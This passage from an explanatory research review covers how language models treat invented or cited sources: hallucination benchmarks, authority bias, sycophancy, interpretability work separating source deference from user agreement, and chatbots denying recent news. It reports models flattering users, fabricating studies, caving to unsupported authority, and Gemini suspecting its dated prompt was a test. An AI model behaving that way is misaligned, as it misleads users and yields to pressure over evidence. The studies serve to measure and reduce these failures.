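| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what is it? |
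|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore explained many terms whose existence it would have doubted if asked directly. Users who cite a source, such as Dr Oskvold's trial, nearly always ask what it means for them rather than whether it exists.

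Presupposition can't explain everything, though. A question about when a term originated also assumes that the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered only 0.9% of those questions, compared with 14.3% of questions about whether the term exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about a date or place leave less room for a plausible answer than questions about meaning. The wording may also exaggerate the gap, since asking "Does the term actually exist?" suggests that it may not.

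Models hallucinated more about invented items whose names looked more natural or were closer to the real concept behind them, but the correlations were only about 0.2.

Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on the meaning of terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 26.4% at 8 billion to 50.9% at 70 billion, though the two models also come from different releases.

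Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer did well on questions about existence and badly on most others. GPT-OSS 20B explained 55% of the invented terms, and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters explained 67%. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS's rate fell to 41%, but this figure covers only the 80% of questions it finished within the length limit. Jung and Gonen did not compare these models with versions trained without reasoning, so the results don't show that reasoning was the cause.

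Specialist training had mixed effects. Averaged over the four basic question types, MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47.2% of invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral, another medical model, hallucinated on 76.0%, compared with 66.8% for the model it was built on. The legal model SaulLM hallucinated on 89.7% of invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for its general counterpart.

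Even when a model abstains from answering, its reply may contain inventions. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 such replies by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of these, or 17.2% of the 64, included something false or non-existent. For example, a Mistral model said the "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving an airport shuttle train and gave a date for it. A user who asked about Dr Oskvold could likewise get an honest "I don't know her" followed by a made-up study by someone else.

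### What unfamiliarity can show

A model could get a perfect score on PhantomBench by declining every question, so Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts, both common (at least 500 appearances in Dolma) and rare (no more than 15). Three of the models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer.

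The comparison with rare concepts matters more for cited sources. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item, abstention on invented items correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real items and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare items, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a similar term. On common items, they more often accepted that the item existed and declined only to give a detail, such as a date.

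Jung and Gonen see this as a strength of the benchmark, because invented items can stand in for rare ones that are hard to test. But it is a problem for someone trying to tell the two apart. If a model treats a rare disease and an invented one in much the same way, its failure to recognise a name can't show that the name is invented. However, the correlation doesn't prove that the abstention rates are the same. A model could abstain 20 points more often on invented items in every setting, and the correlation would still be high.

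PhantomBench also has no category for invented people. Jung and Gonen removed human names from one of their sources for privacy reasons, and the remaining categories cover terms, events, works and places. Dr Oskvold's documentary would fit among the creative works, but Dr Oskvold wouldn't fit any category. The models also answered without web search, which Jung and Gonen note often helps commercial chatbots abstain.

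In one experiment in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B to describe 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. The model declined for 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. The groups are too small to show that it declines more often for obscure people than for invented ones, but there is no sign of the opposite. When Brzezinka added a direction for familiarity to the model's activations, it never declined to describe an obscure or invented athlete and wrote fluent biographies instead.

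In a larger test with athletes, cities, writers and musicians, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 44% of questions about real entities and 62% of questions about invented ones. It declined more than half the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities, which suggests that some refusals came from a general caution about biographies rather than a failure to recognize the name. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM (another Polish family) models each answered all 1,600 questions.

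The models' activations contain more information than these replies suggest. Brzezinka trained probes to separate real names from invented ones. In the four models from the larger test, the probes' AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe scores a random real name above a random invented one, was between 0.86 and 0.93. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the probes were not just detecting fame, because their scores hardly depended on how popular a real name was.

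But a classifier that used only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so some of the probes' success may come from how invented Polish names look. Invented sources in real conversations will look different, particularly when an AI has attached real names to them. A result from a probe like this might justify running a search, but not telling a user that Dr Oskvold doesn't exist.

Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones presumably remember more people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested how many people 36 models could recognise, using models that ranged from small ones to the most capable. Each model received a person's name, role and field, could not search, and was invited to reply "unknown" if necessary. It counted as recognising the person only if it gave a specific, correct fact it could not have guessed from the question.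 On average, 40% of the models recognised a given working researcher, and only 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. For invented people the figure was at most 2%.

These rates make it possible to estimate what a failure of recognition shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone asks the model, that a source is invented. An invented source goes unrecognised about 98% of the time and a real working researcher 60% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the chance of invention to 29%. The same calculation for other kinds of source, using the recognition rates from Li and Shi, gives:

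| Kind of source | Recognition rate if real | Likelihood ratio | Chance of invention, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths Olympiad gold medallist | 12% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Working researcher | 40% | 1.6 | 29% |
| Computer science professor | 55% | 2.2 | 35% |
| Named machine-learning method | 92% | 12 | 75% |

The starting figure of 20% is only an illustration, and the recognition rates are averages, so a particular model may do better or worse. The working researchers had enough citations for a bibliographic database to track them. A model would probably be less familiar with a clinician who has three papers in a regional journal, so failing to recognize her would be even weaker evidence that she doesn't exist.

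The result also depends on how famous the source is supposed to be. Nearly all the models recognised winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. If the user calls Dr Oskvold a Nobel laureate and the model doesn't recognise her, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with the citation, unless she won the prize after the model's training cutoff.

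## How far does a cited authority move a model's answer?

A model with no record of Dr Oskvold may still change its answer because a user mentions her. Researchers usually measure this by asking a question the model can answer correctly, then adding a sentence in which an authority endorses a wrong answer. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so if the model switches its answer, the added sentence is the likely cause. Three studies from 2026 use versions of this test and show that citing an authority can have a large effect on models' answers, but they differ on whether this is a bias or a reasonable response to what looks like good evidence.

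### A note citing a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether Ophelia is a moon of Uranus or Saturn. Each model answered with and without a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with the wrong option. The note didn't name the source or give any evidence. The researchers then counted how many of the answers each model got right without the note flipped to the wrong option with it.

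In seven of the eight models, between 45% and 88% of the answers changed when the note was added. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, said the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, but answered Saturn when given the note.

OLMo-3.1 got only 47% of the questions right without the note, about what it would get by guessing between the two options. Many of its correct answers were probably guesses, which it had no reason to defend. Grok-4.20's flips are more striking because it got more than 90% right without the note and then abandoned 87.5% of those answers.

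The exception was Gemini-3.1-Pro, which flipped its answer 0.6% of the time. The researchers could interpret only 77% of its replies, but they regard the result as real because the same prompts changed every other model's answers. They don't explain what makes Gemini different.

Stronger wording changed more answers. In all five models with downloadable weights, a note that "one source suggests" the answer might be X had the least effect, and a note citing a "verified source" had the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the hedged note and 67% of the time after the strongest one. The notes differ both in how certain they sound and in how much authority they claim, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from authority alone.

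Kumar and Chopra also found that models gave fewer wrong answers when they moved the endorsement from a note into a retrieved document. Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers fell from 85% to 41%. The rates for three other models fell to between 57% and 70%, which is still high given that the document offered no evidence.

### Source deference and user agreement

Kumar and Chopra also replaced the note with a user message that said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong option. Giving in to this user is sycophancy, while following the note is source deference. Developers increasingly train models against sycophancy, and that training should also reduce source deference if the two were the same behaviour.

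| Model | Correct answers that flipped after the source note | Effect of the expert user, relative to the source note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 82.8% | about the same |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

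The self-described expert had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but both models often followed an unnamed source. A test that used only opinionated users would have made them look safe.

Part of the gap comes from the wording, since "pretty sure" sounds weaker than "verified". The researchers retested three of the models with a more uniform format, which identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user and then quoted the same statement. The gap shrank by about two-fifths in each model but didn't disappear.

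To find out whether the two behaviours also differ inside the model, Kumar and Chopra looked for a direction in its activations for each one. The source direction is the average activation on prompts with the wrong source note, minus the average on the same questions without it. The user direction is the corresponding difference for the user's claim. The researchers then removed one direction at a time while the model answered, a method called projection removal:

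h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the model's activation at a certain layer, and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. With α = 1, the formula subtracts all of h's component along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

If both behaviours depended on exactly the same signal, removing either direction should reduce both equally. In Qwen3.5, each removal mainly affected its own cue. The table gives the change in how often the model endorsed the wrong answer, in percentage points:

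| Direction removed | When a source endorses the wrong answer | When a user endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The last row is a control. It shows that the effects don't come from disturbing the model's usual role as an assistant.

GPT-OSS showed a similar split. Removing its source direction cut deference to the source by 77.5 points and slightly increased agreement with the user. OLMo-3.1 fits less well, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, a little more than removing the user direction did. The researchers draw no conclusion from OLMo-2, where removing the assistant direction alone cut deference to the source by 70 points. In Gemma-4, which often followed the notes, none of the directions they tried had much effect on the behaviour. The evidence for separate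 signals comes from three models and is weakest in OLMo-3.1.

### Students, residents and physicians

It is hard to judge how much trust a "verified source" deserves without knowing who verified it. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, used people with recognisable ranks instead. They tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets: one of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams. Each subject had four personas, which in medicine were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician.

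The models received each question alone, then with each persona endorsing the correct answer, and then with each endorsing a wrong one. Each endorsement was one line stating what the persona thought the answer was, without a reason.

Higher ranks generally had larger effects, for good and ill. The clearest case was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the medical dataset MedQA, where it got 54.3% right without an endorsement:

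| Who endorses an answer | Accuracy when the endorsement is correct | Accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

Much of the effect comes from the last step, between the resident and the physician. When a first-year student endorsed the correct answer, the model did worse than when nobody endorsed anything, and two Gemma models also lost eight or nine points. These models seem to have moved away from an answer because a novice chose it, although a medical student's opinion is hardly evidence against an answer, even if it may be only weak evidence for it.

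A wrong endorsement from the physician also made DeepSeek-R1 more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option. Entropy fell by 0.26 after the physician's wrong endorsement and rose by 0.13 after the first-year student's. These averages include correct answers, but more than four-fifths of the answers after the physician's endorsement were wrong, so the model was probably more confident in many of its errors.

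The study's method can't really support its claim that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models write out any reasoning first. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, got about 26% right on MedQA without an endorsement, which is close to chance. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports the same ranking of authorities in three small models on medical questions, and that reasoning only partly reversed the damage.

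Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Truth Is Overridden* that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. This appears to contradict the findings above, but the study varied what users claimed about themselves, while Mammen and colleagues varied the rank of someone else. Kumar and Chopra's results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also suggest that a title may have little effect when users claim it for themselves and much more when they attach it to a third person. If so, "Dr Oskvold says" should sway such models more than "I'm a sleep researcher", although a user can invent either just as easily.

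### Who makes the claim, and who sees the answer

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared more kinds of source, and in more capable models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. For each question that a model answered correctly, they picked the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They then attributed that option to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool that the tested model had called.

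The friend had less influence than the user, and the credible outside sources had far more. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a wide margin.

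Most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user reported the lookup tool's result as when the tool returned it directly. In the formula given earlier, these models behaved almost as if q, the chance that a citation is sound, were 1. That may be reasonable for a tool result the user has just copied, but it is much too high for a half-remembered documentary.

People often explain sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong belief moved answers by about the same amount in both cases. In a separate task, the models made different choices depending on who would receive the reply, so they had understood the instructions.

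This makes it unlikely that the models were flattering the user strategically. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from earlier training on human approval, which can persist when nobody is watching. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only correctness would affect their score, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user, even when the user was watching.

The study's most important result for developers is that some of Claude Opus 5's advantage in resisting users comes from a reluctance to change its answer for anybody. The researchers added questions that the models had first got wrong and had the user or a source endorse the correct answer, so that half of the endorsements were helpful. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone. But it also adopted a credible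 source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

Comparing models can't settle the matter, because a model that is surer of its first answers would also change them less, whoever disagreed with it. The researchers therefore tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models, with system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. These prompts didn't mention other sources, yet the models also followed credible sources less. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

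### Separate directions, shared weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights behind sycophancy in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user's unsupported claim. For each weight w, they used −w·∂ℓ/∂w to estimate how setting the weight to zero would change the loss ℓ. The loss is high when the model assigns a reply low probability, so a large positive value means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely.

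Researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the several billion others to zero. On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Most of the models' general abilities barely changed. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy.

The same cut weakened useful corrections. When Llama had a wrong answer and a credible source gave the right one, the odds it assigned to the right answer typically rose by a factor of about 460 before the cut and about 17 after it. The researchers had chosen the weights without using examples of outside sources, so the two behaviours must depend partly on the same mechanism.

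When they also ran the selection using only claims from credible sources, 30–39% of the selected weights were the same as before. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 70–85% of them, while selecting for factual recall recovered about 1%.

These results seem to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's, but one study intervenes on the model's weights and the other on its activations. Weights are the same for every prompt while activations vary, so the model could use the same weights to process any endorsement and still represent who made it in its activations. Damaging those weights would then weaken deference to everyone, whereas removing the right part of the activation could affect deference to one kind of speaker more than another.

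The figures allow for both overlap and difference. In Qwen3.5, the source and user directions have a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would mean they were identical. This puts them about 24 degrees apart. If a third of the selected weights are shared, the remaining two thirds are specific to one direction or the other.

Kumar and Chopra's own experiments also hint that deferring to sources and yielding to users partly share a mechanism. They steered GPT-OSS with a direction fitted to source notes, then had simulated users repeatedly assert a false premise in conversations that contained no source. Among conversations in which the model first rejected the premise, steering raised the share in which it later gave in from 39% to 91%.

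This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has applied both methods to the same model. It also raises a doubt about projection removal as a remedy. In Qwen3.5, removing a general authority direction reduced agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%, but Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the model could still learn from correct ones. They fitted the direction to both correct and wrong endorsements, so removing it may well have weakened that ability.

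### Bias or reasonable updating?

Kumar and Chopra call the behaviour a bias, as do Mammen and colleagues. The models could often produce the right answer but changed it because of a label that nothing in the prompt supported. Shapira and colleagues see the behaviour as a useful process that sometimes goes too far. They argue that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct. A model has no answer key to check, and good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer.

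Suppose a trivia question has two options and a model is 95% sure of its answer, which is odds of 19 to 1. An independent source that is right 90% of the time endorses the other option. The odds fall to 19 to 9, so the model should keep its answer. If the source is right 99% of the time, the odds fall to 19 to 99, and the model should switch. With two options, the model should go with whichever is more likely to be right, itself or the source.

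Whether a model in Kumar and Chopra's study was right to change its answer depends on how reliable the label "verified" was and how sure the model was of its original answer. If a note really came from a careful fact-checking service, a model would be right to follow it on an obscure question. Switching from Uranus to Saturn because of one unexplained word is much harder to defend.

An endorsement can be stronger evidence when a question has more options. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten. Suppose a source is right half the time and, when mistaken, picks at random among the nine wrong options. Its endorsement then favours an answer over any other by 9 to 1, as much as a 90% accurate source's does when there are two options. The true ratio in Shapira and colleagues' study would be lower, because they chose tempting wrong options, which a mistaken source would pick more often than chance. Even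 so, some of the updating they found was probably justified.

Their results also show that models respond to source quality in roughly the right order. Professors count for more than friends, and a source with a 90% record counts for more than one with a 20% record. A tendency to please the user would probably not produce this pattern on its own. But a correct ordering doesn't show that each change is the right size, so a Bayesian test is the right kind to use. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for separating sycophancy from rational updating.

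Other evidence suggests that some models respond more to whether a source looks authoritative than to whether it is reliable. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A model that relied on the records should then have sided with the other source.

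GPT-6 Sol did so every time. The swap changed 33% of Claude Opus 4.7's choices, about 6% of GPT-5.4's, and less than 1% of Qwen3.5 27B's. Yet all four models answered correctly at least 98% of the time when asked directly which source had the better record. In Kumar and Chopra's study, the words "verified source" caused GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 27B to each change about 45% of their correct answers. The tasks differ, but it is hard to call those changes reasonable updating when a documented track record has so little influence on the same two models.

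Attention may be part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts in the prompt, the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5 27B rose from 1 to 26 percentage points. Putting the facts in a structured record and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points.

GPT-6 Sol's behaviour looks like sensible use of a track record, while Qwen3.5's looks more like a bias. Both are a worry when a user cites Dr Oskvold, because the user supplies the name, the title and the word "trial", and a model that responds mainly to those will treat a real citation and an invented one alike.

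### When the source has a name and a method

The three studies of wrong endorsements leave out much of what happens when someone cites a paper. Most of their prompts endorsed an answer without naming a study or giving an argument the model could examine. The questions had known answers, but people often cite research on questions where the model is unsure, and it might defer even more on those. The models also had to choose an option, so they couldn't say that they had no way to confirm the source.

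Shapira and colleagues included some users who offered an argument, but the arguments were thin, such as saying that eliminating the alternatives supports a certain option. Even so, Qwen2.5 gave in 72% of the time when users offered an argument, compared with 38% when they only pushed back. For Llama, the rates were 90% and 85%.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) is closer to the Oskvold case because it used invented, named sources. The researchers gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or product, each from a different source. The models couldn't have known the answer or recognised the names. They generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. All 13 models preferred a fact with an invented source to one marked as having no source.

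Academic titles had only a weak effect, so "Dr" may add little to an unfamiliar name. Repetition had a stronger effect, and Schuster and colleagues could reverse a model's preference by repeating the claim from the less credible source. A user who mentions Dr Oskvold's finding several times might therefore make it more persuasive without adding any evidence.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how models respond to sources that describe their methods. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as how many customers a company kept. One source disagreed with the rest. In some versions, that source gave only a number. In others, it also described a plausible method and reported statistics that were either valid or impossible. One impossible version gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points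 wide for a sample of 2,400, when a realistic interval would be more than 50 times wider.

When the lone source described a plausible method, the models moved their estimates strongly towards that source. Adding valid statistics moved the estimates further, and adding impossible ones had about 74% of that extra effect. Yet the models almost always spotted the impossible interval when they reviewed the claim about customers by itself. They were much worse at spotting an impossible result in a marketing example, so some of the failures may reflect missing knowledge.

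Models sometimes identified a problem with an analysis but still relied on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called one interval suspicious in its reasoning, then decided to give the analysis significant weight.

Asking the models to check the statistics helped only partly. Pradhan and Goley gave them a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for, and every model that then relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. The researchers call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly too harsh, because Claude Opus 4.5 could tell the two apart to some extent. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the lone source), its score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones.

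## When do models wrongly reject real sources and true claims?

Most of the experiments above tested whether an authority could push a model towards a wrong answer. Models also make the opposite mistake, false doubt. Sometimes a suspicious citation leads a model to reject a true claim. If a user writes that Dr Oskvold proved coffee keeps people awake, a model might correctly doubt the citation but also wrongly doubt that coffee has this effect. At other times the source is real but too recent or too obscure for the training data, and the model treats its own unfamiliarity with the source as proof that somebody made it up.

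### True claims with invented citations

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, studied the effect of suspicious citations with a benchmark called AuthorityBench. They took 110,282 true and false claims from four public datasets covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They paired these with real and invented citations to make 220,564 prompts, about a quarter of which combine a true claim with an invented citation. Each citation names an author, a year and a journal or other venue, and the researchers used 40 different ways of working citations into the text. They also gave the models the claims without citations, as a baseline.

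An invented citation is no reason to think a claim false, so a model that spots one should do as well as it does on the bare claim. All seven models did worse. The table shows the share of replies that the researchers' judge, another AI model, labelled as hallucinations:

| Model | False claim, no citation | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | Reported rise on true claims (points) |
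|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 20.8% | 43.8% | 22.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 21.0% | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 32.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 21.5% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.2 |

For Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the reported rise doesn't quite match the other columns, apparently because the paper used a slightly different baseline for them. In the paper's own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation than on true claims with invented citations, although the paper describes true claims with invented citations as the worst condition in every model.

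Models made the most errors on general knowledge claims. When true claims in this field came with invented citations, the error rate was about 78% for Llama, 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69% for GPT 5.4 mini. Models made the fewest errors on legal claims.

Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. The largest rise was in GPT 5.4 mini, where invented citations raised the error rate only about four points more than real ones did. But "real" here means only that the publication exists. The general-knowledge claims came without academic citations, so the researchers used publications from the other three fields. The science claims came from a collection of exam questions and the science citations from a separate dataset. Across the benchmark, half the citations came from a different field than the claim. In many of these prompts,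 the source exists but probably doesn't support the claim, so it was reasonable for a model to find the citation odd.

Some models seem to make more errors when a citation comes from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7% of legal claims with legal citations and 36% of those with citations from other fields. But the citation's field changed Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate by less than one point, so a mismatch can't explain its 15-point rise.

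The prestige of the venue made no measurable difference. Error rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, across four tiers of journals and other venues, and the tiers did not rank consistently. The position of the citation mattered more. Starting with "According to" followed by the source was one of the two riskiest formats in five of the seven models, while giving only a name and a year was the safest in six. People probably use wording closer to the "According to" format when they cite an expert to a chatbot.

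### Did the models deny the claims?

Suppose a model replies, "I don't know of a paper by Oskvold, but coffee does keep people awake." This is a good answer, but AuthorityBench may have counted it as an error. Its judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, received the reply, the correct label for the claim and details of the citation, and returned a single yes or no on whether the reply was a hallucination. The paper describes the judge's prompt without printing it, and the description doesn't explain how to treat a reply that rejects only the citation. Two researchers also labelled 1,500 of the replies and agreed on 90.7% of them, which shows that people can apply the label consistently. But they too had only one label to cover both the claim and the citation.

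The score could also include errors unrelated to denial. A model might agree that coffee keeps people awake and then make up details of Dr Oskvold's trial. A judge who has the citation's details could reasonably call this a hallucination.

FalseCite, AuthorityBench's predecessor, shows that a citation can affect the judge as well as the model being tested. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) attached made-up citations to about 82,000 false claims and tested three models. With randomly chosen sources, the hallucination rate rose from 24% to 64% in GPT-4o-mini, from 35% to 53% in Mistral-7B and from 62% to 78% in Falcon-7B. Every claim was false, so these results mainly concern false agreement. The researchers told the judge, GPT-4.1, to go by the claim when it couldn't verify the citation, but it still marked down one reply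 because the citation was implausible. It also passed the false statement that a California basketball team plays only in California, which the researchers attributed to its plausible citation of *The Wall Street Journal*.

In AuthorityBench, the three models whose error rates rose most on true claims (Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) made fewer errors on false claims when those had invented citations. Claude's error rate on false claims fell by 6.5 points and Llama's by 13.9. This pattern would appear if citations made a model more likely to reject any claim, true or false. It would also appear if the model questioned only the citation and the judge counted that as rejecting the claim. Neither explanation fits Gemma 4 31B, which did worse on both true and false claims.

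Some errors on true claims are also unrelated to citations. Without a citation, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 32% of true claims wrong, nearly twice its error rate on false claims. That accounts for about two-thirds of its 47% error rate on true claims with citations. Phi-4 Mini also got true claims wrong more often than false ones when there was no citation.

AuthorityBench is good evidence that adding a dubious citation usually makes models respond worse to true claims. It is weaker evidence that the models concluded the claims were false. Scoring each reply's verdict on the claim separately from its verdict on the citation would show whether they did.

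### Denials of recent events

The evidence that models reject things newer than their training data is less systematic but easier to interpret, because the replies are often blunt.

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had training data that ended in September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

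Journalism researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the earlier error came from inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches, not from old data. An automated step determines whether a chatbot searches the web for a given question, and that step can go wrong. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

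The failure to search explains why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it denied the story. A model whose data end in September 2024 could have said so. Perplexity's reply mentioned that its information ran to late 2025, but still told the user the story was probably misinformation.

Chatbots made similar mistakes after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A day later, Perplexity's account on X said he was "still alive", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* lists reports that Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot built into X, also described authentic video as satire. Grok later stated that Kirk had died, citing official statements, but Futurism found it denying his death again the next morning. A training cutoff can't explain this reversal, and Grok's answer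 probably depended on which posts or search results it was given each time.

In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model without an internet connection. Its training data stopped in 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model rejected the date and accused him of trickery. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

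Search results don't always remove a model's doubt. In February 2026 Jeff Kaufman read the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro produced before its answers, and he quotes parts of it in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. When he asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini found current news pages but reasoned that their 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire". It also mistook search results about newer AI models for speculation. In another case it treated the current date in its prompt as a sign that somebody was testing it. Kaufman says the final answers were nearly always reasonable. But thousands of pages confirm who runs a US government department, and the same reasoning might lead a model to reject a new documentary that has only one review.

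These cases can't show how often such denials happen, because people are more likely to write about a chatbot that denies the news than about one that gets it right. Newer models have replaced most of the ones involved. But every new model has a training cutoff too, and the problem can last for months. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes ChatGPT still denying in April 2026 that Maduro had been captured.

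### Why models mistake a gap for a refutation

If the United States had captured a president in 2019, a current model's training data would contain thousands of articles about it, so a model with no record of the capture would be right to doubt a claim that it happened. For an event after the training cutoff, however important, the model would have no record whether or not it happened, so the missing record isn't evidence either way. Hume's Indian prince was in a similar position when he rejected reports of frost, except that a model can know in advance where its experience stops.

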